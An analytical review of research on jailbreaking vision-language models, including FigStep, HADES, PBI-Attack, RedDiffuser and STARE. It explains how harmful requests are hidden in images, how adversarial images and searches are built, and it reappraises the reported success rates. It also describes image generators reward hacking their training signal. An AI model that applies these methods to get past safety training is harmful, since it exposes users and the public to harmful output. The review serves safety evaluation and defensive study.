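*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) uses a black-box method that needs no gradients. It rewrites a harmful question as a short statement, turns the statement into an image and adds neutral text that refers the model to the image.

Putting a harmful question in a picture exploits the gap between text and image safety training. In LLaVA-1.5 and one version of MiniGPT-4, the internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions were easy to separate when the questions arrived as text, but overlapped when they arrived as pictures, even though the models could read the words. A third model, CogVLM, did not show this pattern, because its vectors overlapped for text as well.

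Gong and colleagues wrote 500 harmful questions with GPT-4 and tested six open models. Their attack, FigStep, succeeded on 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% for the plain questions. They checked the answers by hand and counted a question as a success if any of five tries worked. With a single try on a smaller set of 50 questions, the rate was still 82% on LLaVA-1.5 and about 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM.

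FigStep's effect varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. One version of MiniGPT-4 already answered 83.4% of the plain questions, and FigStep added less than two percentage points. CogVLM went from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its starting rate was low mostly because it often replied to questions without a picture by saying that the image contained no such information, and these replies counted as safe.

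FigStep was less effective on commercial models. On the 50-question set, it succeeded on 34% of questions with GPT-4V, compared with 18% for plain questions. Each rate has a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Gong and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to a filter that OpenAI had added to detect harmful text in images. A variant designed to evade it reached 70%, which suggests the filter had been stopping many attacks that the model itself would not have refused.

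In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) turned the same idea into a fixed test set. For each of 1,680 questions in 13 categories, they removed the key phrase from the text and made three images of it: a generated picture, the phrase in print, and the two together, for a total of 5,040 image-text pairs. Because the test set doesn't adapt to the target model's answers, its results are easier to compare across models than those of a search.

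On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate was 41.0% for text alone, 45.4% with the generated image, 71.5% with the printed phrase and 72.1% with both. The printed phrase therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase. The averages understate the effect because the model already failed 79% to 95% of the time without an image in five categories, which cover legal, financial, health and political questions. In those categories, an answer could count as unsafe merely because it gave an opinion or left out a disclaimer. In the other eight categories, which include hate speech, fraud and violence, the average rate rose from about 11% to 56%.

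Liu and colleagues also found that adding an instruction to refuse harmful questions cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77% to 16% on a smaller version of the test. The instruction helped less on models that were worse at following instructions. Some of those models had seemed safe only because they misread the picture or described it instead of answering. A low attack success rate on an old model can therefore be a sign that it reads images poorly, and the rate could rise as the model's vision improves.

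HADES, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, developed, stacks three kinds of picture in one image:

1. The harmful keyword in print, while the text of the request merely refers to it.
2. A generated scene that matches the request. An attacker model rewrites the scene's description over several rounds to make the picture more harmful.
3. A strip of pixels optimised with gradients to make the model start by agreeing.

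The second step resembles the automated loop of later systems, but its feedback comes from a judge model that scores a caption of the picture. The search is therefore optimized to find a harmful picture, without any check on whether the target's answer is harmful. Harmful pictures and harmful answers are related, at least on older models. In a preliminary test on 750 requests, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26% of the requests on their own, 54% with a blank image, and 68% with a harmful photograph that matched the request. For GPT-4V, all three rates were below 8%.

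The full method reached an average attack success rate of 90.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision. It is only partly black-box, since a tester can't compute the third step on a closed model. For open models that read poorly, Li and colleagues also repeated the prompt up to five times until the model spelled out the keyword, so the two rates come from slightly different procedures.

The same basic weakness persists in newer models. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tests 17 recent models, describes combinations of image and text that easily get past safeguards designed for text or images alone.

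### Harmless text and a disguised image

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, hid the harmful content from human viewers as well. The text in their attack is a vague request about whatever the picture shows. The picture looks harmless, but the vision encoder turns it into nearly the same vector as a harmful one. If *g* is the encoder and *x*ₕ the harmful picture, the method changes the pixels of *x* to minimise the distance between the two vectors:

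‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*ₕ)‖

A model such as LLaVA receives only the encoder's output, so it can't distinguish the two pictures. The tester needs gradients through the encoder but no access to the language model. Many open VLMs used an unmodified CLIP encoder, which anyone can download. Preparing an image took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor, and the tester could then reuse the image with different text.

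Three volunteers graded the answers without seeing the inputs. When the harmful picture combined an object with printed words, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, another open VLM. These rates are averages over single tries, a stricter measure than FigStep's best-of-five rates. But each comes from 800 answers to only 32 image-text pairs, so it is less certain than a rate from 800 separate tests would be.

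The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when the researchers matched the image to the vector of a harmful word instead of a harmful picture. CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its vector space, so an image close to a text vector is far from any normal image, and the language model probably can't interpret it.

The choice of harmful picture affected how toxic the answers were more than how often the attack succeeded. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, a picture of printed words alone succeeded about as often as the combined picture (60.4% against 63.3%), but the resulting answers had a lower Perspective toxicity score (33.2 against 46.7).

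The attack's main limit is that the tester has to know which encoder the target uses. If a developer has retrained the encoder or keeps it secret, the match may no longer hold. The attack also did worse against stronger text safety training. Gong and colleagues tried it on a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 and measured success rates of 20% to 32% on three topics, compared with 38% to 86% for FigStep. FigStep is their own method, so the comparison may not be entirely neutral.

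### From a prepared image to a search by query

Unlike the attacks described so far, *PBI-Attack* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses the target's scored answers to decide what to try next. It first prepares an image on an open surrogate model, then improves both the image and the text by querying the target.

The first stage resembles the method of Qi and colleagues. It starts from a harmless picture and a set of harmful sentences *y*ᵢ, and adjusts the picture to minimise this loss:

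L(*x*) = Σ [−T(*x*, *y*ᵢ) + λ‖*h*(*x*) − *g*(*y*ᵢ)‖]

T is the toxicity of the model's answer to the picture and the sentence. The second term is the distance between the picture's vector *h*(*x*) and the sentence's vector *g*(*y*ᵢ), weighted by λ, which the researchers set to 1. A toxicity classifier scores finished text, so its score has no simple gradient with respect to pixels. About this problem, Cheng and colleagues say only that they follow the procedure of Wang and colleagues, who optimised the probability of fixed sentences instead of a toxicity score.

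The second stage requires only the target's answers:

1. Add each of several hundred short text endings to the request in turn, and keep the one that gives the most toxic answers.
2. Keep that text, try 50 random changes to the image, and again keep the best.
3. Repeat until the toxicity score passes a threshold or the search reaches its limit.

The target's answers vary from one query to the next, so the method queries each pair ten times and averages the scores. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. The text endings come from a fixed pool and the image changes are random, with no attacker model writing the candidates. The search therefore identifies which candidates work but not why they work.

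### How black-box is PBI-Attack?

The first stage computes gradients on a surrogate model, and only the second is black-box. When the target is an open model, the surrogate is the target itself, so the 92.5% average that Cheng and colleagues report on three open models is a white-box result. For Gemini, GPT-4 and Qwen-VL, they prepared the image on MiniGPT-4, and the average was 67.3%.

When the search started from a random image instead of a prepared one, success fell from 71.7% to 52.1% on Gemini, from 63.2% to 48.3% on GPT-4, and from 67.1% to 50.6% on Qwen-VL. The prepared image added 15 to 20 points, so about 50% is the fairer figure for what the search achieves by queries alone. With LLaVA instead of MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate, the full method reached only 57% to 61% on the same three targets.

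A further experiment makes it harder to judge how much the prepared image contributes. With the prepared image and no search, the success rate on Qwen-VL was 53.8%. Cheng and colleagues equate this condition with the single image of Qi and colleagues, but in their main results that image has a success rate of only 26.1% on Qwen-VL. Either the two conditions differ in a way that Cheng and colleagues don't explain, or one of the figures is wrong.

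They also describe Qwen-VL as closed, although Liu and colleagues had run it from its published weights. The Qwen-VL result is therefore weaker evidence about commercial services than the results on Gemini and GPT-4.

### The loss on closed models

Cheng and colleagues compared PBI-Attack with most of the earlier methods on all 520 AdvBench requests. These are attack success rates in per cent, with GPT-3.5 as the judge:

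| Method | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | Gemini | GPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 27.9 | 28.4 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Single image of Qi and colleagues | 83.8 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 29.4 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Single image of Niu and colleagues | 76.2 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 28.2 |
| Image and text of Wang and colleagues | 87.5 | 83.2 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
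| *Jailbreak in pieces* | 85.4 | 81.8 | 83.3 | – | – | – |
| FigStep | 80.4 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 37.3 |
| HADES | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.8 | 63.5 | 39.4 | 51.5 |
| PBI-Attack | 94.9 | 93.2 | 89.3 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 67.1 |

Qi and colleagues' single image succeeds on 80% to 84% of requests on the open models, but only 24% to 29% on the three models treated as closed, about 11 points more than with no attack. Poor transfer of pixel patterns can't be the only reason for the drop, because FigStep has no pixel pattern to transfer and still falls from around 80% to between 35% and 38%. The later targets probably had better safety training, and the commercial ones may also have had filters.

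PBI-Attack loses less, presumably because its search adapts to each target. Its lead varies with the baseline and the target model. On Gemini, Cheng and colleagues highlight a 15.5-point lead over one baseline, but PBI-Attack leads HADES by only 8.2 points. On GPT-4, it leads HADES by almost 24 points.

These are rates of harmful compliance, even though the search maximises toxicity. Using different scorers for the search and the final grade makes the result less circular and shows that toxicity can be a useful guide to compliance, at least for this method. On the three open models, a search guided by toxicity did slightly better than one guided by the probability of harmful content. Perspective and Detoxify scores worked about equally well, so the method does not depend on Perspective remaining available.

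The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Wang and colleagues, grading by hand, found that the derogatory image succeeded on 64% of AdvBench requests with MiniGPT-4, compared with 83.8% for the same kind of image and the same model in the table above. The two studies used different samples of requests, but a lenient judge could easily account for much of the 20-point difference. Cheng and colleagues also measured toxicity rates, but their "Any" rate under Perspective covers eight attributes, including flirtation, so it isn't comparable with the six-attribute rates in the earlier studies.

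Adding a system prompt (standing instructions) telling the model to refuse unsafe requests was a simple defence that prevented most of PBI-Attack's successes. The attack's success rate fell to 27.6% on Gemini and 18.4% on GPT-4, compared with 8.7% and 6.6% for plain requests under the same instructions.

PBI-Attack also takes many queries and a lot of time. With 400 text endings, 50 image changes and ten queries for each, a single round would take 4,500 queries, although Cheng and colleagues give no total per request. Preparing the attack on MiniGPT-4 took 27.9 hours, about three times as long as preparing Qi and colleagues' single image. When Cheng and colleagues limited every method to ten hours, PBI-Attack succeeded on 83.3% of requests and Wang and colleagues' attack on 85.4%. With 20 hours, PBI-Attack reached 94.2%, while Wang and colleagues' attack rose only to 87.5%.

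## How much toxicity do hand-designed prompt templates draw out?

A prompt template is fixed text with a gap for something that varies, such as an image or half a sentence. The tester writes a few templates by hand, fills them with many images and sends the results to every target model. This requires no gradients, surrogate model or search, so anyone with access to a chat window could do it on a small scale.

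### Memes, half-sentences and four strategies

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Erol, Padhi and colleagues (2025) tested hand-designed prompt templates on five open models, all now old, from the LLaVA, InstructBLIP, Fuyu and Qwen families. They built three sets of image-text pairs from internet memes and *RealToxicityPrompts*. Their templates follow four strategies that draw on social theories and imitate the ways people manipulate each other.

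The two strategies that raised toxicity the most were toxic prompt completion, which adds a picture to the toxic continuation test, and dark humour, which uses jokes about grim or taboo subjects. Dark humour may work because the model will write some things as a joke that it would refuse to write as a plain statement.

Erol and colleagues scored the answers with the Perspective API. Toxicity and insult were the most common attributes, with mean rates of 16.13% and 9.75%. Qwen-VL-Chat had the highest toxicity rate at 21.50%, followed by LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B at 18.30% and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B at 17.90%.

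The three model rates come from toxic prompt completion alone, not the whole test. The 16.13% mean probably does too, since the five models average about 16.2% on that strategy. Of all 38,128 answers, 3,287 (8.6%) exceeded the cut-off for toxicity or insult. The 16.13% mean is nearly twice that overall rate, and the other three strategies combined must have a rate below 8.6%.

Even 21.50% is not high for a continuation test, since MiniGPT-4 reached 29.2% before any attack in the study by Wang and colleagues. The half-sentences alone could therefore explain much of the toxicity. This doesn't show that the templates failed, because the two studies used different models and may have used different half-sentences.

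Statistical tests confirmed that the two strategies raised toxicity by more than chance would explain. With this many answers, though, even a trivial difference between strategies could be statistically significant. If the answers were independent, the overall rate of 8.6% would have a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points. That standard error also doesn't account for the choice of wording. A dark-humour template written by someone else might draw out much more or much less toxicity, and testing the same template on more images wouldn't reveal that.

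The type of text a template asks for can change the result. In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 12,775 responses from seven open VLMs to just 39 hateful memes. They report that 40% of the hate speech the models wrote was flagged as harmful, compared with a little over 10% of the hateful jokes and slogans. The lower rate for jokes doesn't contradict the dark-humour result, because the two studies compared humour with different alternatives.

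### What changed in the journal version

In 2026, Erol, Padhi and colleagues published a journal version, *Unmasking Toxicity and Vulnerabilities in Large Vision-Language Models*, which adds models from the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. The same two strategies stand out, but the main numbers are different:

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 journal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean for toxicity | 16.13% | 19.32% |
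| Mean for insult | 9.75% | 12.36% |
| Most toxic model | Qwen-VL-Chat, 21.50% | Gemini-2.0-Flash, 46.93% |
| Second | LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, 18.30% | LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, 23.81% |
| Third | InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, 17.90% | Grok-2-Vision-1212, 17.98% |

The extra models can't explain all of this. At their preprint rates, Qwen-VL-Chat and the smaller LLaVA model would both rank above Grok-2-Vision. Either the journal version left them out or their rates changed, so the two columns don't form a single ranking. The journal version also calls its means "toxicity scores", whereas the preprint calls them rates. An answer that scores 0.4 adds to a mean score but not to the share of answers above 0.5.

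Gemini-2.0-Flash, now an old model, had almost twice the toxicity rate of the next model and more than three times its insult rate (47.94% against 14.62%). This is surprising for a commercial model. It may have interpreted the memes more accurately, since a model that misreads the pictures can seem safe, as some did on *MM-SafetyBench*.

### Harmful text, typed or shown as an image

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) used templates to isolate the effect of giving a model a harmful request as a picture of text instead of as typed text. They drew three samples of 140 prompts from AttaQ, a public set of 1,402 harmful prompts in seven categories, including discrimination, violence and deception. They translated the samples from English into Czech, French, German, Slovenian, Spanish and Valencian.

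The pictures showed the request in black type on white, with no other text from the user. Derner and Batistič also ran both versions with a fixed jailbreak instruction in the system prompt. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful or inappropriate, and they checked some of its verdicts by hand. Their study mainly tests harmful compliance, so its rates aren't comparable with those of Erol and colleagues.

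These are the attack success rates for the three models, all now old, averaged over the seven languages:

| Model | Typed | Image | Typed, with jailbreak | Image, with jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.3% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.9% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 3.4% | 11.9% | 8.4% | 13.3% |

Showing the text as an image raised the average rate on every model, but in English it changed the rate little or even lowered it. The English rate rose from 1% to 5% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 2% to 3% on Qwen2-VL, and fell from 11% to 4% on Llama 4 Scout. In Slovenian, the rate rose from 2% to 21% on GPT-4.1-mini, from 9% to 29% on Qwen2-VL and from 5% to 22% on Llama 4 Scout.

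Derner and Batistič attribute the pattern to weaker safety training in languages with less data. This explanation fits the Slovenian and Czech results, but GPT-4.1-mini also went from 2% to 19% in German, which has plenty of data. Machine translation may have garbled some requests, but that can't easily explain the gap between typed text and images, because both versions used the same translation. The models may also have misread some images, and the judge, which the researchers checked only on a subset, may have made errors.

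Discrimination, the category closest to toxicity, had the highest success rate with images, at 17% across models and languages. Requests for personal information had the lowest, at 7%.

The jailbreak instruction had opposite effects on different models. It more than doubled Llama 4 Scout's rate for typed requests, but reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate for images from 16.4% to 11.6%. Derner and Batistič suggest that the instruction may sometimes help the model detect the danger.

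### What a fixed set makes possible

A fixed set of templates requires relatively few queries, and the number is known in advance. Derner and Batistič ran their whole experiment, 35,280 single-turn conversations, on one day. PBI-Attack's search, which works on one request at a time, would use that many queries in about eight rounds.

A fixed set also makes it easy to compare models of different sizes. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses 50,430 pairs of memes and requests, some harmless and others for things such as fake news or scam emails. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the share of harmful answers to harmful requests with memes fell from 70.5% at 3 billion parameters to 50.9% at 7 billion and 8.8% at 32 billion. Without the memes, the rates were 30.0%, 18.1% and 1.9%.

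Lee and colleagues also recorded whether each answer completed the task. With memes, the smallest Qwen model completed 17.2% of the harmful tasks, about the same as the largest at 18.0%. So the smallest model often wrote something harmful without doing what the user wanted. The largest model's completion rate was about twice its rate of harmful answers, so the two automatic scorers disagreed about many answers or the model found harmless ways to do the tasks.

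Testers can also rerun a fixed set when a developer releases a new model. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, did this with 726 prompts written by 26 professional red teamers, half text-only and half with images. The prompts asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, and human annotators rated the answers. Between an older model and its successor, the attack success rate changed as follows:

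- **GPT-4o to GPT-5:** from 19% to 27%
- **Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5:** from 9% to 19%
- **Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large:** from 62% to 55%
- **Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni:** from 39% to 34%

The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, which probably explains part of the increase. The annotation panel also shrank from 17 people to 12, so its standards may have shifted. But a stricter panel should have raised the rates for all four families, and the rates fell for two of them.

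The size of the increases is less certain than their direction, because elsewhere in the article Ford and colleagues give much lower rates for the older models, 4% to 7% for GPT-4o and under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With those figures, the increases would be larger and the improvement in the Qwen models would disappear.

Repeating a test exactly also requires the same scorer, so no one will be able to repeat Erol and colleagues' test exactly after Jigsaw closes the Perspective API. To compare later models fairly with the old ones, researchers would then have to rescore the old answers with another classifier, which is possible only if someone has kept those answers.

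### What a fixed set misses

A fixed set of templates measures a model's average failure rate over the prompts its author chose, whereas an adaptive search looks for the prompts on which the model fails most. Suppose a model gives toxic answers 2% of the time on nine of ten templates and 60% of the time on the tenth. The fixed set gives a toxicity rate of 7.8%. An adaptive search would try variations of the tenth template because it scored highest, and would probably end with a rate of 60% or more.

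If the author had not thought of the tenth template, the fixed set would give a rate of 2%, with no sign that anything was missing. An adaptive search might still find the weakness by changing one of the other nine, especially if an attacker model can write new wording, but each target would then face different prompts. Testers can reuse the prompts a search finds as a fixed set, although those prompts will be tuned to the first target's weaknesses.

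Developers can also train on a published red-teaming set. In *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built 5,200 image-question pairs on misleading content, privacy, safety and fairness. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,600 of the pairs, using answers from GPT-4V as examples. This took about half an hour on one graphics processor and raised the model's average score on held-out questions from 6.27 to 6.88 out of 10.

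The model had not memorised the answers, because the held-out questions were not in its training data. It may partly have learned to recognise the question types, though, since these were the same in both sets. Its score on a separate test of invented details in image descriptions also improved from 2.30 to 2.55, which suggests that some of the gain was more general.

A low toxicity rate on a well-known set of templates can mean that a model is safer or that its developer trained it on similar prompts. Testers can check by writing new templates that use the same strategies and keeping them private. If the model does much worse on the new templates, it has probably learned to handle the old wording rather than to avoid toxic answers in general.

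## How can an image generator be trained against a model it can only query?

RedDiffuser and STARE use reinforcement learning to retrain the image generator based on the target's answers. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several dozen steps, guided by a text description, until a picture is left. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. If the reward is the toxicity of a VLM's answer to the picture, the generator gradually learns to draw pictures that make the VLM more toxic.

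### Rewards instead of gradients

The white-box attacks of 2023 and 2024 needed gradients through the target model. Reinforcement learning avoids this, and Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to apply it to diffusion models. Their method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a random choice. Given the current noisy image *x*ₜ and the description *c*, the generator picks the next, slightly cleaner image *x*ₜ₋₁ with a probability *p* that it can compute exactly. The finished picture *x*₀ gets a reward *r*. The gradient of the average reward J is then:

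∇J = E[Σₜ ∇log *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *c*) · *r*(*x*₀, *c*)]

The term ∇log *p* is the direction in which to change the generator's weights to make a step more likely. Multiplying it by the reward favors steps that led to high-scoring pictures. In practice, DDPO first subtracts the average reward for the same description from each picture's reward, so that steps leading to below-average pictures become less likely.

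This formula only uses gradients from the generator, which the tester controls. The target and the scorer contribute only the number *r*, so the tester doesn't need access to their weights. Black and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward based on the picture's compressed file size, which is hard to control through a description.

The training also generalised. A generator trained on 45 animals and three activities improved on other animals and on new activities. Some descriptions, such as a dolphin riding a bike, never succeeded before training, and improved only because the generator learned from other descriptions. This matters for red teaming because many half-sentences draw no toxic answer at first.

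The main risk is reward hacking, in which the generator learns to make pictures that earn a high reward without doing what the tester wanted. Black and colleagues rewarded one generator when LLaVA's caption matched a description that specified, for example, a number of animals. The generator learned to write an approximation of the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with rewards for beauty, human preference and faithfulness to the description. In red teaming, the generator could learn to exploit errors in the toxicity classifier.

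### RedDiffuser's search for a description

*Red Team Diffuser* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) first described RedDiffuser, which works in two stages. The first searches for a good description of a picture to go with each half-sentence, and the second trains the generator on those descriptions.

In the search, Gemini-1.5-Pro writes descriptions that fit the half-sentence and hint at its harmful meaning. The search stops when a new picture fails to raise the Detoxify score.

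The search is very short. In the published algorithm, Gemini receives only the half-sentence in each round, not the earlier scores, so later descriptions may be no better on average than the first. If so, the second picture would beat the first only half the time, and about half the searches would end with the description they started with. Longer runs of improvements quickly become less likely, and the expected number of pictures per half-sentence would be 1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + …, which equals *e*, or about 2.7.

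### RedDiffuser's reward

The second stage trains the generator with DDPO. Its reward has two parts:

R = (mean of the six Detoxify scores) + λ · (match between description and caption)

For the second part, LLaVA captions the picture, and a measure called BERTScore compares the caption with the description. This keeps the generator from drifting towards pictures unrelated to the description. The weight λ sets how much this part counts, and Wang and colleagues trained four generators with λ at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

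The second part worked as intended. Wang and colleagues checked the pictures with CLIPScore, a separate measure of how well an image matches a text. The original generator scored 44.47. The trained one scored 41.87 with λ at 0, and its score rose with each increase in λ, reaching 44.80. The pictures still changed in mood. Given a description of a school corridor, for example, the trained generators added rubbish and ominous shadows.

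The first part doesn't quite match the "Any" rate, because an answer that already exceeds the threshold on one attribute earns a higher reward if it also becomes more obscene or insulting, even though the rate doesn't change. This may show in the results on the 132 half-sentences used for training. With λ at 0, the trained generator drew obscene answers to 45.0% of them, compared with 39.7% for the search alone, but its "Any" rate was slightly lower.

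Training took 600 updates, each with 24 images on each of six GPUs. If every update used new images, the total would be 86,400. Each image needs one query for the continuation and another for the caption, or about 173,000 queries in all. This is practical with an open model on the tester's own computers, but it would be slow, expensive and conspicuous with a commercial service. Once trained, the generator can produce any number of images without further queries.

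### Which of RedDiffuser's gains could be noise?

Wang and colleagues trained on the first 132 of the 1,199 challenging half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* and held out the other 1,067 for testing. They report that adding more training sentences barely improved results on new ones. These are the "Any" rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, now an old model, in per cent:

| Pictures | Training set, Detoxify | Training set, Perspective | Held-out set, Detoxify | Held-out set, Perspective |
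| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain (first description) | 55.72 | 55.30 | 76.64 | 75.63 |
| Searched description | 64.12 | 58.33 | 77.57 | 77.60 |
| Trained generator, λ = 0 | 61.83 | 58.33 | 79.45 | 79.28 |
| Trained generator, λ = 0.05 | 62.59 | 58.33 | 78.33 | 77.50 |
| Trained generator, λ = 0.1 | 68.70 | 61.36 | 78.70 | 78.16 |
| Trained generator, λ = 0.2 | 63.35 | 62.12 | 79.36 | 78.81 |

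On the training set, Detoxify classified 73 of 131 answers as toxic (55.72%) with a plain picture, 84 (64.12%) with a searched one and 90 (68.70%) with the best trained generator. The difference between any two of these rates has a standard error of about 6 points if they are treated as separate samples.

By that standard, the 13-point gap between the plain pictures and the best trained generator is probably real, at a little over two standard errors. The search's gain of 8.4 points is 1.4 standard errors. Training added another 4.6 points, or six answers, which could easily be noise. A paired test would be more sensitive, since all the conditions used the same half-sentences. But a net gain of six answers would be convincing only if hardly any verdicts had changed in the other direction, which is unlikely when both the pictures and the answers vary at random.

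The 68.70% is also the best of four results. The other three trained generators did slightly worse than the search alone, and all four averaged 84 toxic answers, the same as the search. Even if λ made no difference to toxicity, the best of four generators would tend to score a few points above their average by chance. The Detoxify scores on the training set are therefore not good evidence that training the generator improved on searching for a description.

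The gains are smaller when measured with Perspective, which was not used in the search or the training. The search added 3.0 points under Perspective, compared with 8.4 under Detoxify, and the generator with λ at 0.1 led the plain pictures by 6.1 points, compared with 13.0. Some of the gain under Detoxify may therefore come from answers that it scores as more toxic than they are, although the difference between the classifiers is uncertain with so few prompts.

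Estimates are more precise on the held-out set, where the standard error of a difference is about 1.8 points. Under Detoxify, the search added 0.9 points and the best trained generator added a further 1.9. Neither gain alone is distinguishable from noise. The total gain is 2.8 points, or 1.6 standard errors, under Detoxify and 3.7 points, or two standard errors, under Perspective.

All four trained generators beat the search on the held-out set under Detoxify, and three did under Perspective. These results aren't independent, because the generators were tested on the same sentences, but they suggest that training adds a point or two, much less than the 13-point gap on the training set.

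The search did much worse on the held-out set than on the training set, and the held-out set's higher starting rate of toxic answers, which left less room for improvement, can't explain the difference. On the training set, 58 answers were mild with a plain picture, and the search raised the number of toxic answers by 11, or 19% of those 58. On the held-out set, about 250 answers were mild with a plain picture, and the search raised the number of toxic answers by about ten, or 4%.

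These comparisons are between pictures, so they don't measure whether adding a picture makes the target more toxic. On the training set, plain pictures did no better than the 58.01% for text alone.

### STARE's two levels

*STARE* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2026) trains two models at once, one that edits the text and one that generates the image.

1. **Prompt editor.** A small neural network takes the half-sentence as a vector, shifts the vector by a limited distance and converts it back into text. It makes four edited versions of each half-sentence.
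2. **Image generator.** Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws eight pictures for each edited version, or 32 in all. Training changes only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.

The target, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, then continues the text, and Detoxify scores the continuation. The generator's reward is the toxicity score plus a weighted CLIPScore, which keeps the picture faithful to its description. The editor's reward is the average over its eight pictures plus a bonus for staying close to the original meaning and for producing a vector that converts cleanly into text.

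Both levels learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others from the same group. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, give the basic formula for the advantage *A*ᵢ of attempt *i*, where *r*ᵢ is its reward:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four pictures earn rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the advantage is −0.6 for each of the first three pictures and +1.7 for the last. Training makes the last picture's denoising steps more likely and the others' less likely. In STARE, the editor's group is the four edited versions, and the generator's group is all 32 pictures.

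STARE also penalises the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which adapted GRPO to the kind of generator that STARE uses, found that such a penalty slows early training but prevents much reward hacking. Without it, the pictures became worse and less varied. Longer training with the penalty reached the same reward as training without it and preserved the quality of the pictures. Black and colleagues had pointed to evidence that a penalty might work no better than stopping training early, which these results contradict, at least for image generators.

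Mao and colleagues describe their access as white-box to the generator and black-box to the target. RedDiffuser has the same access, since it also retrains its generator and only queries LLaVA. Needing white-box access to the generator is a limitation when testing a particular closed image service together with a VLM, but a tester interested only in the VLM can choose an open generator.

The target appears to receive the edited text along with the picture, since the published examples pair each continuation with an edited sentence. Some of the edits add insults, which could make the continuation more toxic whatever the picture shows. STARE's full result therefore measures the combined effect of the text and the picture.

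### A gain of 68% or of 3.5 points

The headline claim for STARE is a 68% improvement in attack success rate over the best earlier methods. Mao and colleagues use this term for what is in fact the "Any" toxicity rate under Detoxify. They tested on 1,000 half-sentences sampled from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The main results on LLaVA-1.6, also an old model, were as follows:

| Method | What it changes | "Any" rate |
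| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain picture | Nothing | 11.15% |
| ART | Text, rewritten by two language models | 18.62% |
| STARE, editor only | Text | 22.04% |
| STARE, generator only | Picture | 25.56% |
| DDPO | Picture, from a trained generator | 27.84% |
| STARE | Text and picture | 31.36% |

These rates are far below RedDiffuser's, but the two studies aren't comparable because RedDiffuser used only the deliberately difficult half-sentences. STARE also instructs the target to return only the continuation, so a toxic half-sentence is less likely to be scored again as part of the answer.

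The 68% is the relative increase from ART's 18.62% to STARE's 31.36%, a gain of 12.7 points. ART was designed to test image generators, and Mao and colleagues adapted it for this task. It improves its prompts over five rounds based on the images, but it doesn't use the VLM's answers as a reward or retrain the generator. STARE does both, which gives it two large advantages over ART apart from the details of its design.

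DDPO is a much fairer baseline, because it also retrains the same generator on the same target's answers. RedDiffuser trains with DDPO too, but also uses a search that this baseline lacks. STARE beats DDPO by 3.52 points, a relative increase of 13%. DDPO alone achieves nearly 17 of the 20 points that STARE gains over plain pictures.

With 1,000 test prompts, the gain of 3.52 points is about 1.7 standard errors if the two rates are treated as separate samples. Mao and colleagues report smaller standard errors, which make the gain look clearly significant. But their standard errors are smaller than sampling 1,000 prompts would produce on its own, so they probably measure variation between repeated runs on the same prompts. A paired test could show whether the advantage is likely to hold for other prompts.

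The gain also depends on the settings. With the two lower weights on CLIPScore, STARE's rates were 28.93% and 28.54%, only about one percentage point above DDPO. STARE's rate also ranged from 29.53% to 33.12% depending on the wording of the instruction to the target, a range as wide as its lead.

Mao and colleagues attribute the lead to the two-level design rather than to extra computation. But STARE took a third more GPU hours to train than DDPO (288 against 216). They call DDPO "flat" reinforcement learning, which suggests that it has no prompt editor. If so, DDPO trained the generator slightly better than STARE did without its editor (27.84% against 25.56%), and the full system's advantage comes from editing the text. Testing a DDPO-trained generator with the same editor would be useful.

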